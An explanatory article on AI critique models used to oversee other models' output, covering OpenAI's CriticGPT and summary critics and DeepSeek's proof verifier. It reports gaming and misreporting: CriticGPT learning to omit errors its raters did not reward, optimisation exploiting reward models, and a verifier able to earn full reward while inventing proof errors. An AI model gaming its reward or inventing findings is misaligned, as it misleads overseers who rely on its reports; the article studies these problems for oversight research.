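# Critique models: AI systems that look for errors in another system's output

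## What a critic does and how its reports are scored

A critique model, or critic, is an AI system that reads a piece of work and reports what is wrong with it. The work may be a program, a proof, a scientific paper or an ordinary chatbot answer, and it often comes from another language model. Software companies run critics on code before it enters a product. AI developers show critiques to the people who rate model answers, and some use a critic's verdicts directly to train the model that did the work. The main reason for using critics is the volume of work to check. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) points out that coding systems now write more than people can check thoroughly. Two questions about critics are older than AI and apply equally to journal referees, forensic examiners and auditors: whether a separate reviewer finds errors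 reliably, and how the rewards for reviewing change what the reviewer reports.

A two-line program shows what a critic does. The task, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, use as an illustration, asks for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. The faulty answer reads:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The expression `[[]] * n` repeats a reference to one list instead of creating n separate lists. `n_lists(3)` looks correct because it displays three empty lists, but adding 7 to the first makes it appear in all three. The critique quotes the expression, with the comment "This creates multiple references to the same list" and a warning that a change to one entry will change them all. The correct version, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates a new list for each entry.

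The generator is the model or person whose output the critic reviews. The critic takes the task and the answer and reports specific errors in the answer. A verifier is a critic that also gives a verdict or score on whether the answer is correct. Usage varies, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies "verifier" to any function that scores a response, including one that gives no reasons.

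The same illustration includes another comment, that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. This is a nitpick, a true report that is too minor to be worth the reader's time. A comment that the function crashes when n is zero would be a false alarm, a reported error that does not exist, because Python returns an empty list in that case. A critique with only those two comments would contain a miss, a real error left unreported. These terms are clearer than "false positive", which can mean an invented error in a paper on code review and a wrong answer accepted as right in a paper on verifiers.

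Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports, and precision is the share of the critic's reports that describe real errors. If a program has five errors and a critic makes four reports, three of them correct, recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. Neither number means much alone, because a critic can raise its recall by listing everything that might be wrong and can keep its precision high by reporting almost nothing.

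A scorer also has to decide whether a report "describes" an error. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave credit only when a report explained the root cause of a security flaw. In 68% of the misses, the AI reviewer had commented on a file that contained the flaw but blamed a different mechanism. A scorer who checked only the file would have counted those as successes.

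### Reinforcement learning and reward models

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text and drawing one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model writes several answers to a prompt, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Training doesn't require showing the model a correct answer, and it reinforces whatever raises the reward. A critic's answer is a critique, so a reward of one point for every real bug mentioned, with no deductions, would favour very long critiques.

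Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance by running tests. A critique in prose usually needs a reader, and human readers are too slow to score every attempt. Developers therefore have people rate a sample of outputs and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. Its predictions then serve as the reward for the remaining outputs. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic this way. They sampled several critiques of each answer, paid contractors to rate them, fitted a reward model to the rankings and optimised the critic against it. But a reward model only estimates human judgement, and hard optimisation exploits its errors. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) summarises the standard result, from Gao and colleagues, that when a model trains against a fixed reward model, the predicted score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

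### Why finding a flaw can be easier than avoiding all of them

Whoever writes `n_lists` has to get it right for every n and every later use of the result, while a critic can refute it with one failing case. For example, the critic can show that adding an item to the first of two lists also changes the second. Anyone can confirm this in seconds without trusting the critic.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued more generally in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it across a wide range of fields. The formal version of this idea comes from computer science, where a large class of problems, called NP, have solutions that a computer can check quickly, although most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for finding them in general. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through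 a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A proposed route can be checked by following it, but finding one may take a very long search. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) applies the distinction to learning, proving that a language model can be an accurate verifier while its probability of producing correct answers grows by no more than a constant factor.

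Leike's everyday evidence is less clear-cut. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet two separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would still be expected to agree on 62.5% of decisions (0.25² + 0.75²).

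Checking work is sometimes as hard as producing it, or harder. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei (2025) notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and that a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. He adds that once someone has prepared an answer key or a good set of tests, a tedious check takes almost no effort. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which verification is no easier than generation on factual questions, or is even harder. Leike makes an exception for work designed to deceive. If a program may contain hidden malicious code, a reviewer cannot safely run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the malicious code.

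The larger limit is that finding no flaws does not show that an answer is sound. A single input that breaks a program shows that it is faulty, but showing that no input breaks it takes a proof or an exhaustive check. Without one, a reviewer can check only some inputs. Another program that McAleese and colleagues discuss should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. It checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, so it also opens files in `/safedir_old`. The critic caught this and suggested a stricter comparison of paths. But the program also never resolves symbolic links, which are files that point somewhere else, so a link inside the folder could still lead out of it after that repair. The critique mentioned links too, but a reviewer who noticed only the similar folder names, tested the repair and found nothing more would have passed a program that was still unsafe.

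Several reviewers can all miss the same error. Yang and colleagues ran eight current models on 265 code changes, each with a known vulnerability, and 23 of the vulnerabilities were missed by all eight.

### The same critic on better work

How far to trust a report depends on both the critic and how common errors are in the work it reads. For example, a critic might flag 70% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, it flags 70 faulty answers and 90 sound ones, so its precision, the share of flagged answers that are faulty, is 70/160, or 44%. If a better generator produces only 20 faulty answers in 1,000, the critic, at the same rates, flags 14 faulty answers and 98 sound ones, and its precision falls to 14/112, or 12.5%.

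| | 100 faulty in 1,000 | 20 faulty in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged | 70 | 14 |
| Sound answers flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 44% | 12.5% |
| Faulty answers passed | 30 | 6 |
| Share of passed answers that are faulty | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Seven out of eight of the critic's reports are now false, even though the critic has not changed. Because of this base-rate effect, a critic with fixed abilities will look worse and worse to the people who read its reports as generators improve. The bottom row shows the chance that an output has a fault after a clean review. In the first batch, a clean review cuts that chance from 10% to 3.6%, which is useful but well short of a guarantee.

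A critic's precision also rises when more of the test items are faulty, so a high figure is little guide to its performance elsewhere unless that share is known. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports that language models screening software tasks for problems had a precision of 93% to 95%, close to that of senior human annotators. But one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, also flagged 61.5% of the items it should have left alone. The published rates imply that about 89% of the test items were ones the models were supposed to flag. With the same rates on the batch above, which had 100 faulty answers in 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4 would flag 92 faulty answers and about 554 sound ones, and its precision would drop from 93% to 14%.

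### When a report is worth making

Whether 44% is good enough depends on the costs. Suppose that a critic suspects an error and that p is the probability that the error is real. A true report saves B, the damage the error would have done. Checking any report costs the reader V. A false alarm costs a further F, through a needless change to working code, say, or a reader who stops paying attention. The expected value of making the report is

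pB − V − (1 − p)F

which is positive when p(B + F) exceeds V + F. So the critic should report when

p > (V + F) / (B + F)

This reporting threshold follows from a formula that Trębacz and colleagues published for OpenAI's deployed code reviewer. With V = 1 and F = 2, an error that would do 10 units of harm is worth reporting above a probability of 3/12, or 25%. For an error that would do 3 units of harm, the threshold is 3/5, or 60%. A sensible critic therefore reports a possible data loss at a lower probability than a possible small inefficiency.

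For a nitpick, B is smaller than V, so the threshold exceeds 100% and the report is not worth making even if it is certainly true.

With B = 10 and every flag assigned its batch's average probability, the critic gains 700 from its 70 true reports in the first batch and loses 160 on checking and 180 on false alarms, for a net gain of 360. In the second batch, it gains 140 and loses 112 on checking and 196 on false alarms, for a net loss of 168. The critic behaves identically in both batches, but readers of the second would do better to switch it off or raise its threshold for flagging errors.

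The harm done by a critic's mistakes varies just as much between uses. When a critic's reports are used only to train another model, no person reads them, so V is close to zero and one false alarm among thousands does little harm. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks in training, but they prioritize precision in the reviewer that programmers see. They warn against using one verifier for both jobs.

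The formula assumes that the critic's estimate of p is reasonably accurate. If a critic is 90% confident in its reports but only half of them are correct, it will submit reports it should have withheld whenever the threshold is between 50% and 90%. The formula also treats F as the same for every false alarm, but the tenth in a morning probably does more harm than the first, because by then the reader has begun to skip reports.

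### Where the known errors come from

Measuring recall requires a count of all the real errors, including those the critic missed. Testers have three main sources for that count, and each biases the result differently.

One way to know exactly what a critic should find is to plant errors in sound work and keep a record of them, as with `n_lists`. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than bugs that people had already noticed in model output, so recall measured on them will tend to be too low. Cruder planting makes recall too high. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented references, reports that GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the fakes made by altering a real reference and 66% of those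 that a language model had written itself. A tester who had used only altered references would have overstated how well the tool detects the fakes that models produce unaided.

Recall can also be measured on errors that people have already found. Yang and colleagues traced publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, OpenSSL and other large projects back to the code changes that introduced them, then asked eight models to review those changes. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1% across the models. These errors are more realistic than planted ones, but they include only those that somebody eventually discovered. If undiscovered flaws are harder to see, which seems likely, then recall over all flaws is lower than the published figures. The models' training data may also have included public records of the flaws, though a comparison of flaws fixed before and after the training cutoffs showed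 no clear difference.

A list of human findings also reflects what people care about. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) scored AI reviewers against the concerns that people had raised about instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to work in a project. Two of the more thorough reviewers recovered 3.9% and 3.2% of those concerns. Some of the misses were worse than saying nothing, but recall counts them the same. In one case, a file referred to a folder that did not exist, and the AI reviewer praised the folder structure.

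The remaining option is to have experts grade the work and list its errors. *AACR-Bench* (2026) starts with human review comments on 200 pull requests (proposed changes to a program), adds comments generated by models, and has experts check them all, which yields 1,505 comments. Experts can include errors that nobody fixed at the time, but they can also overlook some. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) examined an expert list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests and found that it lacked 41 concerns raised by at least three independent tools. Manual inspection confirmed that many of these were bugs. At least three of the listed issues were wrong or debatable. Most of these researchers work for the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for vendors whose tools it ranks, as they disclose, but others can check the gaps they reported.

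An incomplete list of errors makes precision look too low, because correct reports of unlisted errors count as false alarms. Zhang and colleagues add that it makes recall look too high, because the total is too small. But the effect on recall depends on how many of the unlisted errors the critic finds. Suppose a critic finds 68 of the 136 listed issues, a recall of 50%, and all 41 extra concerns are real. If it found none of the 41, its true recall is 38% (68/177). If it found all of them, its true recall is 62% (109/177), and the incomplete list made both its precision and its recall look too low.

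Some researchers don't publish a precision figure because a comment that matches no known problem may still be valid. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports only how many known problems each reviewer finds, for this reason. Asking people to judge each comment afresh is an unreliable remedy. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug described to them in advance, but much less on whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem.

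For small programs, tests can replace the expert. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) counts a program as defective if it passes the tests its generator could see but fails a hidden set. This identified 110 defective programs without human or model judgement. If a critic flags a program that passes every test, the flag may still be correct, because the program may have a fault that the tests don't reach.

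## OpenAI's critics for human raters, 2022 and 2024

OpenAI built its first critics to help the people who rate model answers. Their ratings train the reward model, so if raters keep missing some kind of error, the generator earns rewards for answers that contain it. Two studies, from 2022 and 2024, tested whether people notice more errors when they read a model's critique. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

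### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used summaries that cover one aspect of a text. In one example, a story's narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and the last line names him "Minecraft Steve". The summary of the story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game.

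The team trained a single model to imitate the work of contractors, without reinforcement learning. The contractors wrote summaries, listed flaws in model-written summaries, judged whether model-written critiques were helpful, and revised summaries to fix the flaws. Because the same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, the critic was no more capable than the generator.

In the main experiment, contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage. For each summary, one contractor worked alone, while another also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, each with a score for how helpful it was likely to be, and could copy any of them into the list. The contractors who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. For model-written summaries, the share in which contractors found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the summaries' average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9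 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, typically omissions, but the number of major flaws also rose.

Contractors could have produced longer lists simply by copying whatever the model offered, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they copied. To check, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and record what the flaw was. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a forum post by a former colleague of the team, reproduces one of these summaries, picked at random. It answers a question about what happened to someone called Yafa in the winter of 1990, and in it Israeli soldiers take away Yafa's mother. The model's critique corrected this to Yafa's father.

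Contractors found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time when they worked alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged all the other flaws that contractors reported, and accepted 73% of those from unassisted contractors and 71% of those from assisted ones. Recall therefore rose while precision hardly changed. Because assisted contractors reported more flaws, they also raised more false alarms. The published averages imply about 0.23 rejected reports per summary without critiques and 0.39 with them.

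Contractors needed almost no extra time to find the additional flaws. In an earlier trial, they found an average of 0.74 flaws in 6.3 minutes without help, 1.06 flaws in 5.8 minutes with four critiques, and 1.31 flaws in 6.3 minutes with eight. But summaries are easy to check, and Saunders and colleagues warn that results on an easy task may not carry over to hard ones.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critics keep up as generators improve. Larger models wrote summaries that contractors found harder to fault, but their critiques of their own summaries improved faster. When their summaries were flawed, larger models were therefore more likely than smaller ones to critique them helpfully. The trend was less consistent on artificial puzzles, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it fundamental. Even their best critic model wrote helpful critiques substantially less often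 than people did.

An appendix reports an important negative result. The team had first tried to help raters compare answers and pick the better one, which is what raters who produce training data usually do. It took the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the right answer and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Critiques written by people gave a statistically significant improvement. The model's critiques gave an improvement too small to distinguish from noise, and the team dropped the task because it needed so much labelling to show any effect. The study showed that the model's critiques helped people find more flaws, which is a step towards choosing the better answer, but it did not show that they helped people make that choice. The former colleague, who was enthusiastic about the work, called it "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach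 would succeed in practice.

### Recognising a flaw without being able to describe it

A critic is useful to a rater only if it can describe the problem. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: producing a good answer, recognising a bad one, and describing what is wrong with it. To measure all three on the same scale, they had the model write two answers to a question and compared different ways of choosing between them.

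The baseline was an answer chosen at random, which measures what the model can produce. To measure recognition, OpenAI's researchers chose the answer that the model estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. To measure description, they had the model write a critique of each answer, asked a person whether the critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and chose the answer with the better result.

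A perfect chooser would score 75% against the random pick, with ties counted as half. The two picks are the same answer half of the time, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5, and the chooser has the better answer the rest of the time, which contributes 0.5 × 1. A chooser with no ability would score 50%.

On summaries, both methods beat the random pick, but the model's own estimate did better than its critiques, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues infer that the models could detect some problems that they did not put into words. If so, a rater who relies on critiques will miss errors that the critic could, in some sense, have flagged. Saunders and colleagues also give a less worrying explanation, which is that the estimate may respond to a writing style common in flawed summaries rather than to the flaws themselves, and a critique cannot honestly cite that style as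 an error.

Results on the puzzles varied. Recognition also did better than critiques on a logic task, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The critiques had some help there, because a program discarded any invalid ones, while nothing corrected the model's estimates.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues found many errors of the opposite kind in code, which critics could describe but a classifier missed. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still described the planted bug about 54% of the time. A low score from the classifier is therefore a poor reason to skip the critique. They tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to bring out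 everything a model can detect.

### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues called their critic CriticGPT. It belonged to the GPT-4 family and started from the same partly trained model as the ChatGPT version they compared it with. The 2022 critic had learned to critique summaries by imitation, but they used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to critique Python code, taken mostly from the data used to train ChatGPT.

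A contractor first edited a subtle bug into an answer from ChatGPT and wrote an explanation of it, as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor then ran an existing critic three times to confirm that it missed the bug at least once. If a critic catches a particular bug with probability d, the chance of at least one miss in three attempts is 1 − d³. A bug that the critic catches half of the time therefore has an 87.5% chance of passing this test, and one that it catches nine times out of ten has a 27% chance. The rule, which the team did not strictly enforce, mainly removes bugs that a critic almost always finds. This suits training, because a planted bug helps a rater rank critiques only when some of them mention it and others don't. The team updated the critic twice during data collection, so later bugs had to get past a better critic.

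Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program: three from models and the explanation written when planting the bug. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether it pointed out the planted bug
- whether it missed any other clear and severe problem
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one invented problem
- how concise it was
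- how good it was overall, compared with the other three

Separate questions help when a single score would hide the rater's reasons. For example, one critique might correctly describe a serious bug but add a false claim, while another makes two accurate but trivial complaints. The first is probably more useful despite its error.

Contractors tended to score their own explanations higher than independent raters did. McAleese and colleagues report this without testing the cause. One possible reason, given the set-up, is that the contractor had planted the bug and written the explanation to fit it, so the explanation always covered that bug and its author already understood it. An independent rater had to follow the explanation from the text alone. The form did not show who had written each critique, but contractors could presumably recognise their own. Even so, they sometimes rated a model's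 critique above their own. In the later evaluation, the team made sure that nobody rated their own work.

The team then fitted a reward model to the overall rankings and trained the critic against it. The critic got no separate reward for naming the planted bug, which served to show raters what a good critique should contain.

To test how much the planted errors mattered, the team also trained critics only on comparisons of unmodified answers. These critics did far worse on both planted and natural errors, although GPT-4 judged this test and no human rater confirmed the result. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among raters was the cause. Without a known bug, a rater has to work out whether each obscure claim is true and also notice what all the critiques missed. Many unmodified answers contain no severe bug, so raters have little basis for telling a good critique from a bad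 one and may rank them by style.

If two raters each pick the better critique 90% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). If each is right only 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A reward model fitted to such rankings gets little information about which critiques are correct.

After reinforcement learning on planted bugs, CriticGPT made fewer comments and fewer of them were spurious, but on natural errors it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It had learned which comments its raters rewarded and stopped making some others, even when they would have been correct. Some of the difference also came from ChatGPT's larger compute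 budget. CriticGPT had better recall and precision than a version of ChatGPT trained with a budget closer to its own.

### A bonus for each highlighted problem

To get longer critiques without retraining, the team added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The search makes the critic open a quotation, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, removes their endings, and makes the critic open another quotation in each. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the other three. The search then picks the critique with the highest value of

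reward score + λ × number of highlighted problems

where λ is a bonus that the researchers set. The invented scores below show how the choice depends on it. Critique A describes one serious bug. B adds two less certain comments, and C adds three more that look doubtful.

| Critique | Highlights | Reward score | Total with λ = 0 | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
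| A | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| B | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | **2.3** | 2.9 |
| C | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | **3.2** |

With no bonus, the search picks A. Going from A to B adds two comments and lowers the reward score by 0.3, or 0.15 per comment, so the search prefers B to A once the bonus exceeds 0.15. Going from B to C lowers the score by 0.3 per added comment, so the search picks C once the bonus exceeds 0.3. The bonus has a similar effect to lowering the reporting threshold, because it sets how much another comment can reduce the critique's predicted quality before the search rejects that comment.

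The formula gives the same bonus for a real bug as for an invented one. Only the reward score penalises false alarms, so the search works only as well as the reward model recognises them. When the team ran the same search on ChatGPT's critiques, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which gave averages of two to five highlights per critique, and used the setting with an average of four for most of their results. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because collecting ratings and training a model separately for each one was too expensive.

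### What the critic and the contractors caught

The team tested CriticGPT on programs with bugs that contractors had planted and on programs with natural errors from ChatGPT that an earlier rater had noticed and described. On the natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's critiques also in 63%. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), quotes the figure for the comparison with ChatGPT. On the planted bugs, which resembled CriticGPT's training data much more closely, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time.

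It also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the reviewers caught fewer bugs, in order of importance: they wrote fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find.

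Part of CriticGPT's lead over the contractors reflects how much each side wrote, which weakens the comparison. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch a bug, and the search pushed CriticGPT to make more of them. McAleese and colleagues are also certain that some people could outperform the models. Their result covers the contractors who were producing the ratings, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to give those contractors help.

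The special training made a large difference. The team estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a larger ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch planted bugs as often as CriticGPT did without the search. The estimate applies only to planted bugs.

The models raised many more false alarms and nitpicks than people did, though CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT. For example, CriticGPT's critique of the `/safedir` program also listed opening files only for reading as a problem that could create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues say that the critic overstated the severity of such issues. They also acknowledge that at least one comment in another sample, a review of a short encryption program, described a bug that did not exist.

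Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started with a review form that already contained its comments. They often deleted some comments and left others unchanged, but less often added their own, so they acted mainly as a filter. Consistent with this, the teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, and their rate of false alarms and nitpicks fell between those of CriticGPT and unassisted people. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60% of comparisons, slightly less than the 63% for CriticGPT alone, though the margins of error overlap.

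Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, write that the critic could not help the team exceed the AI's own performance. That holds for comprehensiveness and overall preference. But for a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any setting of the search. People can therefore improve a critique by removing false alarms, even if they find no more real bugs.

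### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

For their most quoted result, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they were unlike those in the critic's special training. Whenever CriticGPT identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

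The 24% covers only the "flawless" answers that the critic flagged, and the paper doesn't report how many it flagged. The figure therefore doesn't show that 24% of all "flawless" answers had serious problems, or that critiques made raters four times as observant. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, downgrading 24% of those would mean downgrading 6% of the whole set, the same share as a second rating without critiques. Even then, the critic would have saved work by directing reviewers to the quarter that contained the problems.

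OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem in a critique. Nobody checked the downgraded answers independently, so some of the 24% may be sound answers that reviewers marked down because of a mistaken critique.

### From more bugs found to better training

CriticGPT was meant to improve the data used to train other models. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would be to train one code-writing model on ratings from contractors assisted by CriticGPT and another on ratings from unassisted contractors, then compare the code the two models wrote. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and that better ratings lead to a better model.

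McAleese and colleagues tested the first of these assumptions directly in one experiment. They took difficult programming-contest problems and paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and some of them saw a critique of each. The critiques made no significant difference. Saunders and colleagues had a similarly weak result with pairs of summaries, but in this task the right answer was not in dispute. McAleese and colleagues attribute the result to unequal effort, since they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would challenge a person, while the critic, an early version without the search, had only one attempt at each solution. A critic with more computation might have done better, but they did not study this in any depth.

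The programs in the main tests were also far easier to review than most working software. The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), or a few dozen lines of code. The critic never had to look at a second file, and almost every bug could be traced to one place. Trębacz and colleagues, who later built OpenAI's deployed code reviewer, say CriticGPT shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

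Planted bugs may also not resemble natural ones, a concern that later work supports. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that AI agents inserted deliberately with bugs they introduced accidentally while adding a feature to a program. The accidental bugs had a more natural mix of types. Models trained on them did about 2% better than models trained on deliberate bugs, with half as many examples. Those models were learning to fix software, so the result may not carry over to critics, but it suggests that training critics on accidental bugs would be worth trying. McAleese and colleagues had already proposed training models to produce more realistic errors.

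Natural errors that people have already caught are a biased sample too. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find in software projects with those that the projects' maintainers fix. About 85% of the agents' reports were valid, but only about 7% matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. The agents more often found logic errors that make a program behave in subtly wrong ways, while people more often found visible failures and behaviour that contradicted the program's description. If CriticGPT had similar strengths, a test on errors that raters had already noticed would show little of what it could add.

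Assistance can even make ratings worse. McAleese and colleagues point out that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that may harm training. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a generator can learn to exploit a bias that all the ratings share. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, shows how such a bias could arise. People who saw a language model's suggested labels worked no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions so readily that the overall distribution of labels moved towards the model's.

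How much people defer to an AI checker seems to depend on what they see. Jain and colleagues had raters check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 80.6% of the time. But people did better on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the checker was least confident, with 71.3% accuracy against its 60.5%. The team therefore gave only those sentences to people, and tried ten forms of assistance. Raters relied too much on the checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they became more accurate if the checker was right and no less accurate if it was wrong, and the combined system's accuracy reached 91.3%. Even this form of assistance stopped helping as the raters gained practice.

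CriticGPT gave contractors the riskier kind of help, because the form already contained a list of finished objections and they had to find a reason to delete each one. The results from fact-checking suggest instead showing the rater the suspicious line, and perhaps a failing input, and leaving the conclusion to them. Neither OpenAI study compared critiques with any other form of help.

McAleese and colleagues left open whether a language model ends up writing better code when its raters read an AI critic's objections first. *EnGRICH* (2026) examines the step from ratings to a trained model, but it uses critiques written by people, so it does not answer that question. It describes a reward model that learns from these critiques as well as from people's choices between answers. The reward model improved as the number of answers with human critiques rose from zero to 12,000, with the choices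 held fixed at 60,000 pairs. The researchers also measured the performance of language models trained against the reward model.

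## DeepSeek's proof checker and the check on its objections

CriticGPT could influence a generator only through the people who read its critiques. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek instead used a critic's score directly as the reward for a model that writes mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the critic, and why it then trained the critic to check objections as well as raise them.

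AI companies had mostly trained models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can compare with an answer key. But many theorems have no numerical answer, and a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Shao and colleagues add that models trained this way judge proofs poorly and often accept ones with obvious flaws. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step mechanically and are far more reliable, but they only accept proofs written in a formal language. DeepSeek's verifier checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, without a reference solution.

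### Full reward for an invented error

The verifier summarises the issues it finds in a proof and then gives a score. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 means it has a fatal error or a severe gap. A proof that relies on a result from a paper without proving it cannot score 1.

To train the verifier, the team took 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had one of DeepSeek's general models write proofs. That model tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the team prompted it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample on the three-point scale. As long as the verifier's analysis had the required format, its reward was

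1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A short proof that √2 + √3 is irrational shows what is wrong with this reward. Suppose that r = √2 + √3 is rational. Then r² = 5 + 2√6, so √6 = (r² − 5)/2 is rational too, which is false. The algebra is correct, but the proof never shows that √6 is irrational, and an expert might give it 0.5 because of that omission. Four possible analyses would earn these rewards:

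| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The proof assumes without argument that √6 is irrational | 0.5 | 1 |
| The proof makes a small slip, because r² is 5 + √6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The proof assumes that √6 is irrational, which is a fatal gap | 0 | 0.5 |
| The proof has no issues | 1 | 0.5 |

The analysis in the second row reports a slip that doesn't exist, yet it gets the same reward as the correct analysis and twice as much as the one that finds the real gap but exaggerates it. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability because the verifier can get full reward for giving the right score even if it invents the issues.

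The formula also favours the middle score when the verifier is unsure. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of being sound, a 40% chance of being fatally flawed and a 20% chance of having a minor fault. A score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average, while a score of 0.5 earns 0.6. The verifier therefore does best with a score that requires its analysis to identify a minor fault, even though the proof has only a 20% chance of having one.

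### Meta-verification

DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which means checking whether the issues in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. CriticGPT's raters had marked invented problems on a form. DeepSeek instead had experts grade a set of the verifier's analyses at 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The verifier's reward then became

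format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of the analysis

where the format term is 1 or 0 and the quality is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, an analysis with a quality of 0 earns nothing even if its score is exactly right. If the team had averaged the last two terms instead, the invented slip in r² would still have earned half of the full reward.

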